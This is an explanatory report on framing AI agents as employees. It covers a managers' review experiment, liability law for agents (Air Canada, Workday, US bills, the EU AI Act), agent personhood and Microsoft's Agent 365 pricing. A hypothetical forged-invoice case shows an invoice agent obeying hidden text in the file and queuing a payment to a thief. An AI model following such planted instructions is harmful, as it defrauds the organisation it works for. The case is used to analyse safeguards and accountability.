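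A company can set up an account without this framing, or use the framing without an account, but in practice companies often do both. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI employee as an agent with a standard, formal role in an organisation, which may include access to data, a set of tasks or some authority to act. Its example, an agent called Heath Ledger, does nearly the same job as the invoice agent. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and drafts a memo for the manager, who has to sign off before any payment is made. It also has a job title and a monthly performance review, though it could match invoices just as well without them.

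A chart can also show what an agent may do without making it anyone's subordinate. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) describes a chart proposed by Paul Cheek, a professor at MIT, that would show which systems each employee and agent can use and which budgets they can spend from. The invoice agent would be listed with five systems and a €1,000 limit. Cheek has built a prototype but has not found a company that uses such a chart.

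### How common the practice is

In summer 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" as it did people. After a backlash, it withdrew some of the "rights" it had planned for them, according to *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). Lattice had also laid off 15% of its human staff. The bank BNY has "digital employees" on its payments team, as Wiles and colleagues note, citing a 2024 page from the bank.

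Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, about 85% of them in the United States. Among them, 31% said their organisation's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. Fortune (2026) cites a higher figure from a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG, in which 76% of executives viewed agentic AI more as a coworker. But that question was about the executives' own views, not how their organisations present AI.

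The 23% is a share of managers, not of companies. The researchers recruited them from a research firm's network of professionals, and about 82% already used AI at least weekly, so the practice may be rarer elsewhere. Listing agents was more common in large companies. Of the managers whose organisations did so, 31% worked for one with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others. Three quarters of the managers with agents on the chart said their organisation also presents AI as a tool.

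### The experiment

About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the same managers to check five documents and gave them 20 minutes. Managers in human resources got job descriptions, and managers in finance got budget documents. The researchers had planted errors in all of them. Everyone in a field saw the same documents, but a random draw determined which of three introductions a manager read first:

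| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Who drafted the documents | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Time working with the manager | "Recently started" | Six months | Six months |
| Reports to the manager | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| On the department's chart | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |

Of the 1,261 managers, 857 came back for the experiment. The researchers removed 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813, with 261 to 278 in each group.

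They measured the quality of each review with a score called F1, which combines two figures. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the errors that she catches. The formula is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of them correctly, her precision is 8/12, her recall is 8/20 and her F1 is 0.5. A manager who flagged every line would catch all the errors but have low precision.

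The managers could then ask for another person to review the documents. About 98% of the AI-tool group did so when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers repeated the question with reward tickets at stake. A manager who asked gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. Finally, each manager divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among herself, her team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

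### What the label changed

Across all the managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The average F1 in the AI-tool group was 0.48, and the label lowered it by 0.003. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so a large effect on managers in general is unlikely. Nearly a quarter of the AI-tool group could not correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents. This weakens the test, because the introduction is unlikely to have influenced managers who didn't absorb it.

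The results were different for managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. The table gives F1 on a scale of 100, and the changes are in points compared with the AI-tool label:

| Outcome | All managers: AI-employee label | Agents on chart: level with AI-tool label | Agents on chart: AI-employee label | Agents on chart: human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | 0 | 44 | −7 | +5 |
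| Asked for another review, with a stake | +2 | 50 | +22 | −14 |
| Accountability assigned to self | −1 | 51 | −9 | +6 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | +3 | 19 | +8 | Not applicable |

Accuracy fell by 7 points, about 16% of its starting level, and requests rose by 22 points, or 44%. The human label did not have these effects. Its estimated effects in this group were in the opposite direction, but they are too imprecise to show that managers check a person's work better than a tool's.

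Wiles and colleagues think that calling an AI an employee changes whose work a document seems to be. A manager who writes a draft with a tool sees it as her own and expects blame for any errors she misses, whereas she sees a subordinate's draft as someone else's work. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said that if you call your spreadsheet Steve, you may eventually be convinced that "Steve made a mistake". According to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, one manager told the researchers almost the same thing about an agent named Kevin.

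On this account, the label has little effect at companies that have never put software on an org chart, because managers there don't find it believable. They probably read "ALEX-3, your AI employee" as marketing. The account also holds that managers take the role seriously when their company has formally put software on the chart.

The experiment can't rule out a more charitable explanation. Managers in these companies may have learned that their own AI employees do good work, or that a colleague always reviews the output after them. Checking less would then be a sensible habit in their own offices, and they may have brought it to the experiment.

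The extra requests for review could also mean either that managers wanted to avoid blame or that they knew they had done a poor job. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, reports that a later version of the paper calls the pattern a "hot potato" effect, because managers pass the work on before anyone can blame them. Asking was often the right decision, though. In the companies with agents on charts, managers caught an average of 37% of the errors under the AI-tool label and about 30% under the AI-employee label, so most of them probably stood to gain tickets by asking. The March draft's measure of whether managers asked when they should have rose by about 17 points under the AI-employee label. Nobody observed what another reviewer would have caught, so the study cannot show whether the final documents would have been worse.

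### How much weight the result can bear

The group that reacted to the label is small. If 23% of the 813 participants had agents on their organisation's chart, that is about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. Only 713 participants have accuracy scores, which would leave about 55 people from this group for each label.

The sample was small, so the estimates are imprecise. The label's effect on accuracy differed by 8 points between companies that put agents on their org charts and companies that don't, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points. For requests with a stake, the difference was 25 points, with an interval of 8 to 42. For the share of accountability that managers assigned to themselves, the difference was about 10 points, but the interval just includes zero. The evidence is strongest for the extra requests and weakest for the shift in accountability, though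 press accounts tend to report all three findings with the same confidence.

Random assignment makes the comparison between labels fair within this group, but the companies that put agents on their organisation charts were not chosen at random. They are larger, and their managers are more junior and use AI more. Wiles and colleagues tested whether daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry could explain the result, and none produced the same pattern. Another difference between companies, such as how they normally organise reviews, could still explain it.

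A subgroup result is more convincing if researchers announce the test before they see the data, because otherwise they could try many subgroups and report the one that worked. The team registered the experiment in advance as *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026). The public part of the entry lists the three labels, the main outcomes and an expected sample of about 790, but it does not mention organisational charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. Heil writes that the split by charts was not the primary one the team had registered. The finding is best treated as a good reason to run a second experiment, this time with enough managers from companies that list agents on their charts.

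### Sixteen, seventeen or eighteen per cent

Sources give three different figures for the accuracy result. The March 2026 draft, which its authors marked as preliminary and which supplied the detailed figures above, gives 16%. HCAMag reports the same figure from the July version, subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", and also notes that the label barely affected most managers. Heil gives 17% from a later version. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of a Harvard Business Review article by three of the paper's co-authors and a colleague, gives 18%.

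The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure slightly different things. The 16% in the March draft is the fall in F1, which also counts false alarms. BCG's summary says that managers "identified 18% fewer errors", which sounds like recall, the share of errors caught. In the draft, recall fell by 7.1 points from an average of 37%, or about 19%. Measured from the roughly 39% that the draft's statistical model implies for this group, the fall is 18%. BCG does not explain its calculation, so this is a guess. By either figure, a manager in these companies would catch about seven of 20 errors with the AI-tool label and about six with the AI-employee label.

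BCG's summary attributes the 18% to "a study of more than 1,200 managers", but the comparison behind the figure involved roughly 110 people. The summary doesn't say that the study found no average effect or that the figure comes from a subgroup, and this omission is more serious than BCG's arithmetic. O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article, *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), likewise presents the 18% as what "people" did. Rogelberg also leaves out the average, and adds that the AI-employee group worried more about losing their jobs. In the March draft, that worry is associated in the survey with how leaders talk about AI, but the label in the experiment did not produce it. Krass and HCAMag both state that the effect was confined to the subgroup.

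The researchers' advice is milder than their article's headline. Matthew Kropp of BCG, a co-author, told Rogelberg that they were not telling companies to keep AI off their org charts or to avoid naming it. He wanted companies that put AI on the chart or name it to expect a change in behaviour and manage it.

### Do people blame the AI or themselves?

Another set of experiments seems to contradict the shift in accountability. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people in four studies to imagine a mistake in a bank's loan department, such as discrimination against applicants. In some versions a person had worked with an AI, and in others with another person. Participants assigned the person 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI, even when they imagined themselves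 as that person. The researchers attribute this to a belief that an AI has less freedom to act than a human colleague. They did not preregister the studies, and the participants judged a story without doing any of the work.

Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI teammate with a human one, whereas in their main result, Wiles and colleagues compare an AI employee with an AI tool. Both findings could be right if people hold themselves most responsible for a tool's work, somewhat less for an AI colleague's and least for a human colleague's.

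The March draft also includes a human label, so its figures allow a closer check. In companies without agents on charts, managers assigned themselves roughly 7 points more accountability for the work of an AI employee than for that of a human employee, which agrees with Nyilasy and colleagues. In companies with agents on charts, they assigned themselves about 15 points less. These differences are rough because they combine separate estimates from small groups. But they suggest that people don't naturally blame the AI, and that a company may teach them to do so by putting agents on its chart.

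### What this means for Nadella's proposal

None of the three introductions mentioned an account, a login or a permission, so the experiment provides no evidence against giving agents identities, which Nadella asked for in June. ALEX-3 differed from the AI tool in its name, its six months of service, its reporting line, its place on the chart and the statement that it, not the manager, had drafted the documents. One or more of these differences might have caused the effect.

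To test Nadella's actual proposal, researchers would need four groups of managers. They could tell each group that the drafts came from software with or without its own account, and either describe the software plainly or introduce it as a colleague. If the account alone made managers careless, companies would have to weigh that against the better logs and narrower access it brings. There is no obvious reason to expect this, because most managers never see a directory entry. The effect of a chart like Cheek's is less clear. It has no reporting lines, but it lists agents alongside staff, and the survey counted workflow charts as well as organisational ones.

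The framing matters to Nadella's proposal because some of the controls depend on a person's decision. The payment system will hold an invoice above €1,000 whether the agent is called Ivy or Invoice checker, but the finance manager then has to check the amount and the bank account and decide whether to approve it. The subgroup result concerns this kind of checking. If the manager treats the payment as Ivy's work, she may approve it too easily or forward it to a colleague who assumes she has already checked it.

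Her attention would be a weak safeguard whatever the agent was called. Across the experiment, managers whose AI was labeled a tool caught about 41% of the planted errors. They were working under time pressure on unfamiliar documents, so she may do better with her own suppliers' invoices. But testing how many bad payments its managers approve should matter more to a company than the agent's name.

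Microsoft's products let companies choose whether to give an agent a persona, and those that do usually hope it will help staff accept the technology. The experiment found no sign that the AI-employee label made managers more willing to adopt AI. However, managers with that label were 13 percentage points more likely than those with the AI-tool label to know who had drafted the documents. That could help because a reviewer who forgets that software wrote something may look for the wrong kinds of mistake. A plain name might have the same effect, but nobody has tested that.

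Because the evidence is so limited, a company that already has a popular agent called Ivy doesn't need to rush to rename it. For a new agent, a plain description is the better default, because a persona may do harm and has no demonstrated benefit. The approval screen could read "You are approving this payment. Software prepared it", and list the finance manager as the agent's sponsor. Wiles similarly told HCAMag that every agent should have a human owner who answers for what it does wrong.

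## Who answers for what an agent does

People who ask who is accountable for an agent may be asking about traceability, responsibility or liability. Traceability means knowing which agent acted and on whose authority. Responsibility, as companies use the word internally, means having to explain a mistake and correct it. Liability means having to pay for the harm or face punishment under the law. A company can settle one of these without settling the others. For example, it may know from its log which agent acted but not who should pay for the harm, or its insurer may cover a loss that nobody in the company ever explains.

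Suppose a thief sends the finance manager's company an invoice for €8,400 in the name of one of its real suppliers. The thief has hidden text in the file claiming that the supplier has changed banks. The invoice agent accepts this and queues a payment to the thief's account. Because the payment is above €1,000, the payment system holds it and shows the manager the new account number next to the one in the supplier list. She approves the payment without comparing the two. The company has by now made its finance director the agent's sponsor. When the company discovers the loss, the manager blames the agent and the finance director blames the manager. The company blames Microsoft, Microsoft blames the developer of the model, and the developer blames the company for trusting a model with payments.

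### Employees and agents in law

In law, an employee is a person who works under an employer's direction in return for pay. If an employee harms someone in the course of their work, the employer is generally liable, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. For example, an employer is liable if its driver carelessly injures a cyclist while making deliveries, but usually not if the driver has borrowed the company van for a holiday.

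The word "agent" also has a legal meaning, much older than the one in computing. A legal agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal, and whose actions can bind the principal. If a company authorises a purchasing clerk to order paper and she orders 500 boxes, the company owes the supplier the price. It may owe the price even if it told her to order only 50, provided it had given the supplier good reason to think she could order more.

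An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal agent under present law. Both roles belong to persons, a term that in law covers companies as well as people. Unlike a person, the invoice agent can't agree to terms, owe duties or pay damages, and an entry in Entra doesn't change that. American law on electronic contracts does use the term "electronic agent", but for an automated tool whose orders can bind the business that uses it. If the invoice agent emailed a supplier an order for 500 boxes of paper, the company would probably have to pay for them.

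Taken literally, the comparison with employees would make companies liable for more harm than they are now. An employer is liable for a clerk's carelessness even if it chose, trained and supervised the clerk well. When a company's software harms an outsider, the outsider often has to prove that the company itself was careless, for example because it gave the agent access it didn't need. If courts treated agents as employees, the outsider wouldn't have to prove this, but the court would have to decide what it means for software to be careless.

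### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its software in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a British Columbia case. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested he could apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's staff later told him he couldn't. He claimed the difference of $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation* (2024).

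The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there (Sookman, 2024).

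The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies generally answer for what their employees tell customers. According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt had to establish that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him untrue or misleading information, and that he relied on that information and lost money. He didn't have to show how the chatbot worked. A supplier who relied on a wrong answer from the invoice agent could bring a similar claim.

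The decision is a limited guide to AI agents. It does not bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong statement, not an action such as a payment. Lenczner Slaght (2024), another law firm, notes that apparently neither side presented evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it. The tribunal therefore did not have to consider whether a software supplier should share the cost.

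A later American ruling does concern a supplier, and it depends on the legal meaning of "agent". In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant brought a discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated the work of rejecting candidates to it. She did not find that Workday had discriminated. Under that theory, the legal agent is Workday, which can hire lawyers and pay damages, not its software.

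### When an agent harms a stranger

Moffatt at least knew whom to sue, because he was the airline's customer. Liability is less clear when an agent harms someone who has no dealings with the company using it, for example by breaking into her computer. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if nobody told the agent to break in. It is also unsettled whether the victim should blame the model's developer or the company using the agent. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

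Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. He and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Their argument depends on existing law reaching the creators, which the experts doubt. A victim could still sue for negligence but might lose if a careful company's agent did something nobody could have foreseen.

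Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close the gap, but none is law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). According to Stanciuc, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026) and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

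The draft SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the draft concerns safety standards and government testing of the most advanced models. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House published an outline on 19 November 2026, which Rep. Sara Jacobs's office presented in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and followed it with draft text on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford note that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

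A good argument for this rule is that a developer can test a model once for everybody and can change it, whereas a stranger can do neither. But the developer doesn't decide what access a customer gives an agent. If a company lets the invoice agent read all its suppliers' contracts and send email to anyone, much of the danger comes from the company's own choices. Making only the developer pay would give the company less reason to be careful.

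Legislators could instead make several companies liable to the victim for the same harm. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has drafted a model state bill that imposes joint and several liability on the chain of companies behind a frontier model (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Under this rule, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable company, which then has to recover the others' shares. Suppose the invoice agent leaks a supplier's prices, the supplier loses €10,000, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the company using the agent, 30% to Microsoft and 20% to the model's developer. The supplier could collect all €10,000 from Microsoft, which would then try to recover €7,000 from the other two. If the company using the agent had gone bankrupt, the supplier would still get its money, and Microsoft and the developer would bear the bankrupt company's €5,000 share.

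A large supplier can undo much of this with contracts that make its customers cover its losses. The institute's separate bill on strict liability would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses. The AI LEAD Act is a Senate bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the act would bar developers from imposing terms on business customers that unreasonably limit liability. But if a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a business customer might be held liable in its place.

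### What the EU requires of companies that use AI

The EU's AI Act works mainly by imposing duties on companies before anything goes wrong. It doesn't define "agent". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Act regulates AI systems, and an agent built on another company's model creates separate duties for the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. If the finance manager's company bought a finished invoice agent from Microsoft, Microsoft would be the system's provider and the company its deployer. If the company built the agent itself, it could be both.

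The strictest duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Nannini and colleagues list invoice processing as a typical use of agents in finance, and treat it as high-risk only if the agent assesses creditworthiness. The invoice agent would therefore normally fall outside these rules, but could come under them if the company also used it to assess the creditworthiness of self-employed suppliers.

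A company that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must check that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk, and report serious incidents. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and people have a right to know when one helps make a decision about them.

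The Act's oversight requirement goes further than Entra's sponsor field, because the overseer must understand the system and have the power to intervene. For a high-risk agent, a company would have to give the sponsor training, time and a way to stop the agent, or appoint someone else to oversee it.

These duties don't apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). For ordinary systems such as the invoice agent, companies already have a more modest duty to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with them.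 Teaching the manager about hidden instructions in invoices would be a sensible measure.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Traceability would then be required for using such an agent, as well as useful after an accident.

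The Act doesn't settle who compensates a victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers defective software, but only individuals can claim compensation under it, so the finance manager's company could not use it to recover the €8,400.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

The law already treats companies as persons that can own property, make contracts and defend lawsuits, though they have no bodies or feelings. Legislators could in principle create a similar status for AI agents. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a law.

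One practical argument for this status is that it could help a victim who cannot prove whether the developer, the supplier or the user was at fault. If the agent had its own insured fund, she could claim from it and leave the companies to settle fault among themselves. Legal status could also close the gap Weil described, because the law could then impose duties on the agent directly.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that rights to hold property and make contracts would give advanced AI systems a reason to cooperate with people, because the systems would benefit from trade and have something to lose in a conflict. Their argument concerns future systems that pursue their own goals, whereas the invoice agent has no use for property. Others argue for legal protection because AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, but that question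 is separate from who pays for a forged invoice.

The main objection is that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Pope Leo XIV made this point to a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on his religion. If Air Canada's argument had worked, Moffatt would have been left with a claim against a chatbot that owned nothing. People's habits may add to the risk. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) describes how giving an AI a job title can change where managers place responsibility, though the effect appeared only in companies that already list agents on their organization charts.

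How much a victim could recover depends on whether an agent's liability would add to the company's or replace it. If it replaced the company's, a business could give its riskiest work to an agent with a fund of €1,000, and a victim who lost €8,400 would be €7,400 short. Legislators could prevent this by requiring adequate insurance. But they could require the company to buy that insurance without making the agent a legal person, just as many countries require car owners to insure their cars.

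For the agents that companies use now, the objection is stronger than the case for personhood. A company chose the invoice agent, gave it access and can switch it off. Legal status would be more useful for an agent that kept running after its owner disappeared, or whose owner nobody could identify. Even then, registration might solve much of the problem. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents that would have to operate like fiduciaries, who must by law put a client's interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

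### Who answers for the forged invoice

The five parties in the invoice case each have a point about somebody else, but each also has something to answer for:

| Party | Whom they blame | What they still have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | The agent | Why she approved the payment without comparing the account numbers |
| Finance director, as sponsor | The manager | Why nobody had tested the agent and the approval step with forged invoices |
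| The company | Microsoft | Why its payment system let anyone approve an unknown account with one click |
| Microsoft | The model's developer | Whether its product did what it had promised |
| The model's developer | The company | How well the model resists hidden instructions, and what it told customers about this |

An agent's actions are easy to trace if the company set it up properly. The log shows that the Leeds invoice agent opened the file and queued the payment on the manager's behalf, and that she approved it. But the log can't show that the hidden text caused the agent's mistake. To test that, the IT department would have to run a copy of the agent on the same file, with and without the text.

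Inside the company, responsibility should go to whoever could have changed what failed. The manager has to answer for her approval, but she can't redesign the payment system. If the company only reprimands her, the agent and the screen will be unchanged when the next forged invoice arrives. The finance director, as sponsor, needs to get the cause investigated and decide whether the agent should keep working in the meantime, but he doesn't need to know how the model reads a file. The best fix is for the payment system to refuse any account that differs from the supplier list until someone has phoned the supplier. The IT department can build that rule, and the finance director should make sure that it does.

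The thief is liable for the whole €8,400, but the company may never find him. It should call its bank at once, because the bank may still be able to stop the transfer. If the company owed the real supplier for a delivery, it generally still does, since paying the thief doesn't settle that debt. The company therefore bears the loss unless it can pass it on.

The company is unlikely to recover much from the manager, because many countries limit what an employer can claim from an employee for an honest mistake. A claim against Microsoft would depend on the contract, and software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability. The company would have a stronger case if Microsoft had promised a control that blocks such payments and the control had failed, but here the payment system was the company's own. A claim against the model's developer would be harder still, because the company may have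 no contract with it, and many courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss without one.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might not help either, because it concerns actions against third parties and the company was using the agent itself. The developer could also dispute whether the payment was "unintended", since the manager had approved it. If the agent had instead emailed the supplier's contract prices to the thief, the supplier would much more clearly be a third party. It could sue the company under existing law and, if the draft became law, probably the model's developer too.

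## What the idea means for Microsoft's revenue and for jobs

Microsoft sells much of its office software by the seat, which is a licence for one employee. The monthly fee is the same however much the employee uses the software. A company with 1,000 office staff buys about 1,000 seats, so Microsoft earns more when the company hires and less when it cuts jobs.

AI agents threaten this arrangement. If the invoice agent takes over a clerk's work and the company doesn't replace her when she leaves, Microsoft loses a seat. If Microsoft also runs the agent in its data centres, its costs go up. The Information describes a paradox in which software makers sell seats for office workers while promoting AI as a way to employ fewer of them. Rajesh Jha, an executive vice president at Microsoft, suggested solving this by selling seats for the agents too.

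### From seats to seats plus usage

In November 2025, Nadella said Microsoft's business was also "per agent", which sounded much like Jha's idea. In 2026 he described a different plan, in which customers pay for each person and for the work their agents do. On Microsoft's April earnings call, he told investors that any of its per-user businesses "will become a per-user and usage business", and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked them to think of "a seat or a worker plus an agent" (Microsoft, 2026).

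He explained the reasoning in June, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. A thousand agents that query a company's data day and night use far more computing than one person does, and somebody has to pay for it, but customers want a predictable bill. Nadella therefore wanted to keep charging per seat, describing the seat as "a set of usage entitlements", and to charge separately for use beyond that allowance. He was less keen on charging by results, because a customer who does well doesn't want to share the gain.

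Other sellers are still trying several ways of charging at once. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists a $2 charge per conversation, credits at $500 per 100,000, and monthly fees per user.

Microsoft is preparing for the risk that customers will cut seats, but so far they haven't done so overall. According to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), paid business seats for Microsoft 365, its office suite, grew 5% in the year to September, while revenue from the online version grew 17%, so much of the revenue growth came from higher revenue per seat. Usage charges also contributed, mainly from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers.

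### What Agent 365 costs

Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, according to Microsoft. It is also part of E7, a $99 bundle that includes the Copilot assistant and E5, an office suite with extra security. Everyone who works with, manages or sponsors an agent that uses the paid functions needs a licence, but one licensed employee can sponsor any number of agents. If only the finance manager and the finance director deal with the invoice agent, the company pays $30 a month, and if 40 colleagues also ask it about their suppliers' payments, the company pays $630. A large company can buy these licences only for employees who already have E5 or equivalent security products.

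Microsoft may have considered charging for each agent. In November 2025, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) described a notice in which Microsoft said administrators would assign an "A365" licence when they approved an agent. Microsoft withdrew the notice within days, and Miller found no explanation. Microsoft now charges per person on the grounds that every agent has a user, owner, sponsor or manager. It adds in its licensing FAQ that Agent 365 has no usage charges "yet".

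A company can follow part of Nadella's advice without buying Agent 365. Agent identities, the registry and basic controls such as blocking an agent come with any Microsoft cloud subscription. Insider-risk policies, threat detection and rules against data leaks require an Agent 365 licence. The FAQ lists audit logs as both included and licensed, so a buyer would need to ask which records are free. Separate computers for agents cost $0.40 an hour each. Running one around the clock for 30 days would cost $288, almost as much as a month of E7 for three employees.

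### 1,000 seats and 500 agents

Suppose a firm pays for E7 for 1,000 employees, at $99,000 a month. It then cuts 100 jobs and introduces 500 agents. Its new bill depends on how Microsoft charges:

| Way of charging | Calculation | Monthly bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person only | 900 × $99 | $89,100 | −10% |
| Per person, plus $15 per agent | 900 × $99 + 500 × $15 | $96,600 | −2% |
| Per person, plus 100 hours of computer time per agent | 900 × $99 + 500 × 100 × $0.40 | $109,100 | +10% |
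| A full seat for every agent | 1,400 × $99 | $138,600 | +40% |

The fees per agent are hypothetical, while the other two rows use Microsoft's published prices. To make up for the 100 lost seats, Microsoft would need to charge $19.80 per agent or sell about 50 hours of computer time per agent a month. The computer time would be less profitable than the seats because Microsoft has to supply the computers. Many agents also don't need their own computer.

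Charging per agent would also discourage firms from following Nadella's security advice. A firm that paid for each identity could save money by combining five agents into one. That agent would hold the permissions of all five, and the logs would list all their work under one name. Charging per person avoids this problem.

Microsoft can also gain from per-person charging if agents lead customers to buy more expensive licences. Suppose the firm had started with E5, at Miller's figure of $57 a month, and then added Agent 365 for all 900 remaining employees. Its monthly bill would rise from $57,000 to $64,800 despite the job cuts, and the workforce would have to fall below 792 before Microsoft earned less than at the start. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Nadella for Stratechery, asked whether E7 was a response to a decline in seats. Nadella replied that seats were still very important and helped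 customers to budget, which didn't quite answer the question.

### Fifty million registered agents

"We already have 50 million agents in Agent 365," Nadella said at Microsoft's Ignite conference on 17 November 2026 (Duprey, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*). A registered agent is an entry in a customer's registry, which covers Microsoft's own agents, agents the customer has built or bought, and agents copied from other companies' platforms. An administrator who connects one of those platforms can therefore add hundreds of entries without anyone creating a new agent.

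A large part of the 50 million agents probably dates from before Agent 365's launch in May, although Microsoft wrote that organisations had registered them since then. On 29 April, two days before the release, Nadella told investors that companies were managing "tens of millions of agents" in the product. Microsoft (2026) reported nearly 40 million in July, and the total is growing quickly.

The figure doesn't measure useful work. An agent that somebody built one afternoon and never used again counts as much as the invoice agent. Microsoft also said in October that customers had by then used Purview to audit 7.6 billion agent activities. Divided among 50 million agents, that is about 152 each, fewer than the 200 actions the invoice agent would log in one working day. The comparison is rough because the two totals may cover different agents, but it suggests that many registered agents do very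 little.

Even a busy agent may not be worth its cost. Duprey cites the research firm Gartner's forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, partly because of rising costs and unclear value. At Ignite, Microsoft announced a tool that compares spending on AI with the time saved and the estimated financial value. Customers should check those estimates against their own accounts, since Microsoft earns more when they conclude that agents are worth the money.

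### Is the proposal a sales argument?

Nadella's advice to companies that agents need identities, sandboxes and policies is also a sales argument, because Microsoft sells products for all three. In April, five weeks before the podcast, he told investors that he expected Agent 365 to grow because "agents will increasingly need tools for identity, governance, security, and more". In the Stratechery interview, he used the same needs to explain the E7 bundle. He said that anyone with an agent immediately has to secure it, observe it and find a sandbox for it, and that selling the tools for this separately would send customers "down the chase of five different things".

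But the advice can still be right even if Microsoft profits from it. Many people who don't profit from Agent 365 recommend the same measures. Surapani and colleagues want agents limited to what a person has delegated, as do Ibrahim and Li at Huawei, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. The incidents in Anthropic's security tests also strengthen the case for sandboxes that work. However, several of the proposed standards for delegation come from people whose employers sell tools like Agent 365.

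The researchers support the controls but not necessarily Microsoft's version of them. SPIFFE, the identity standard that Otsuka and colleagues rate most highly, has a free, open-source implementation.

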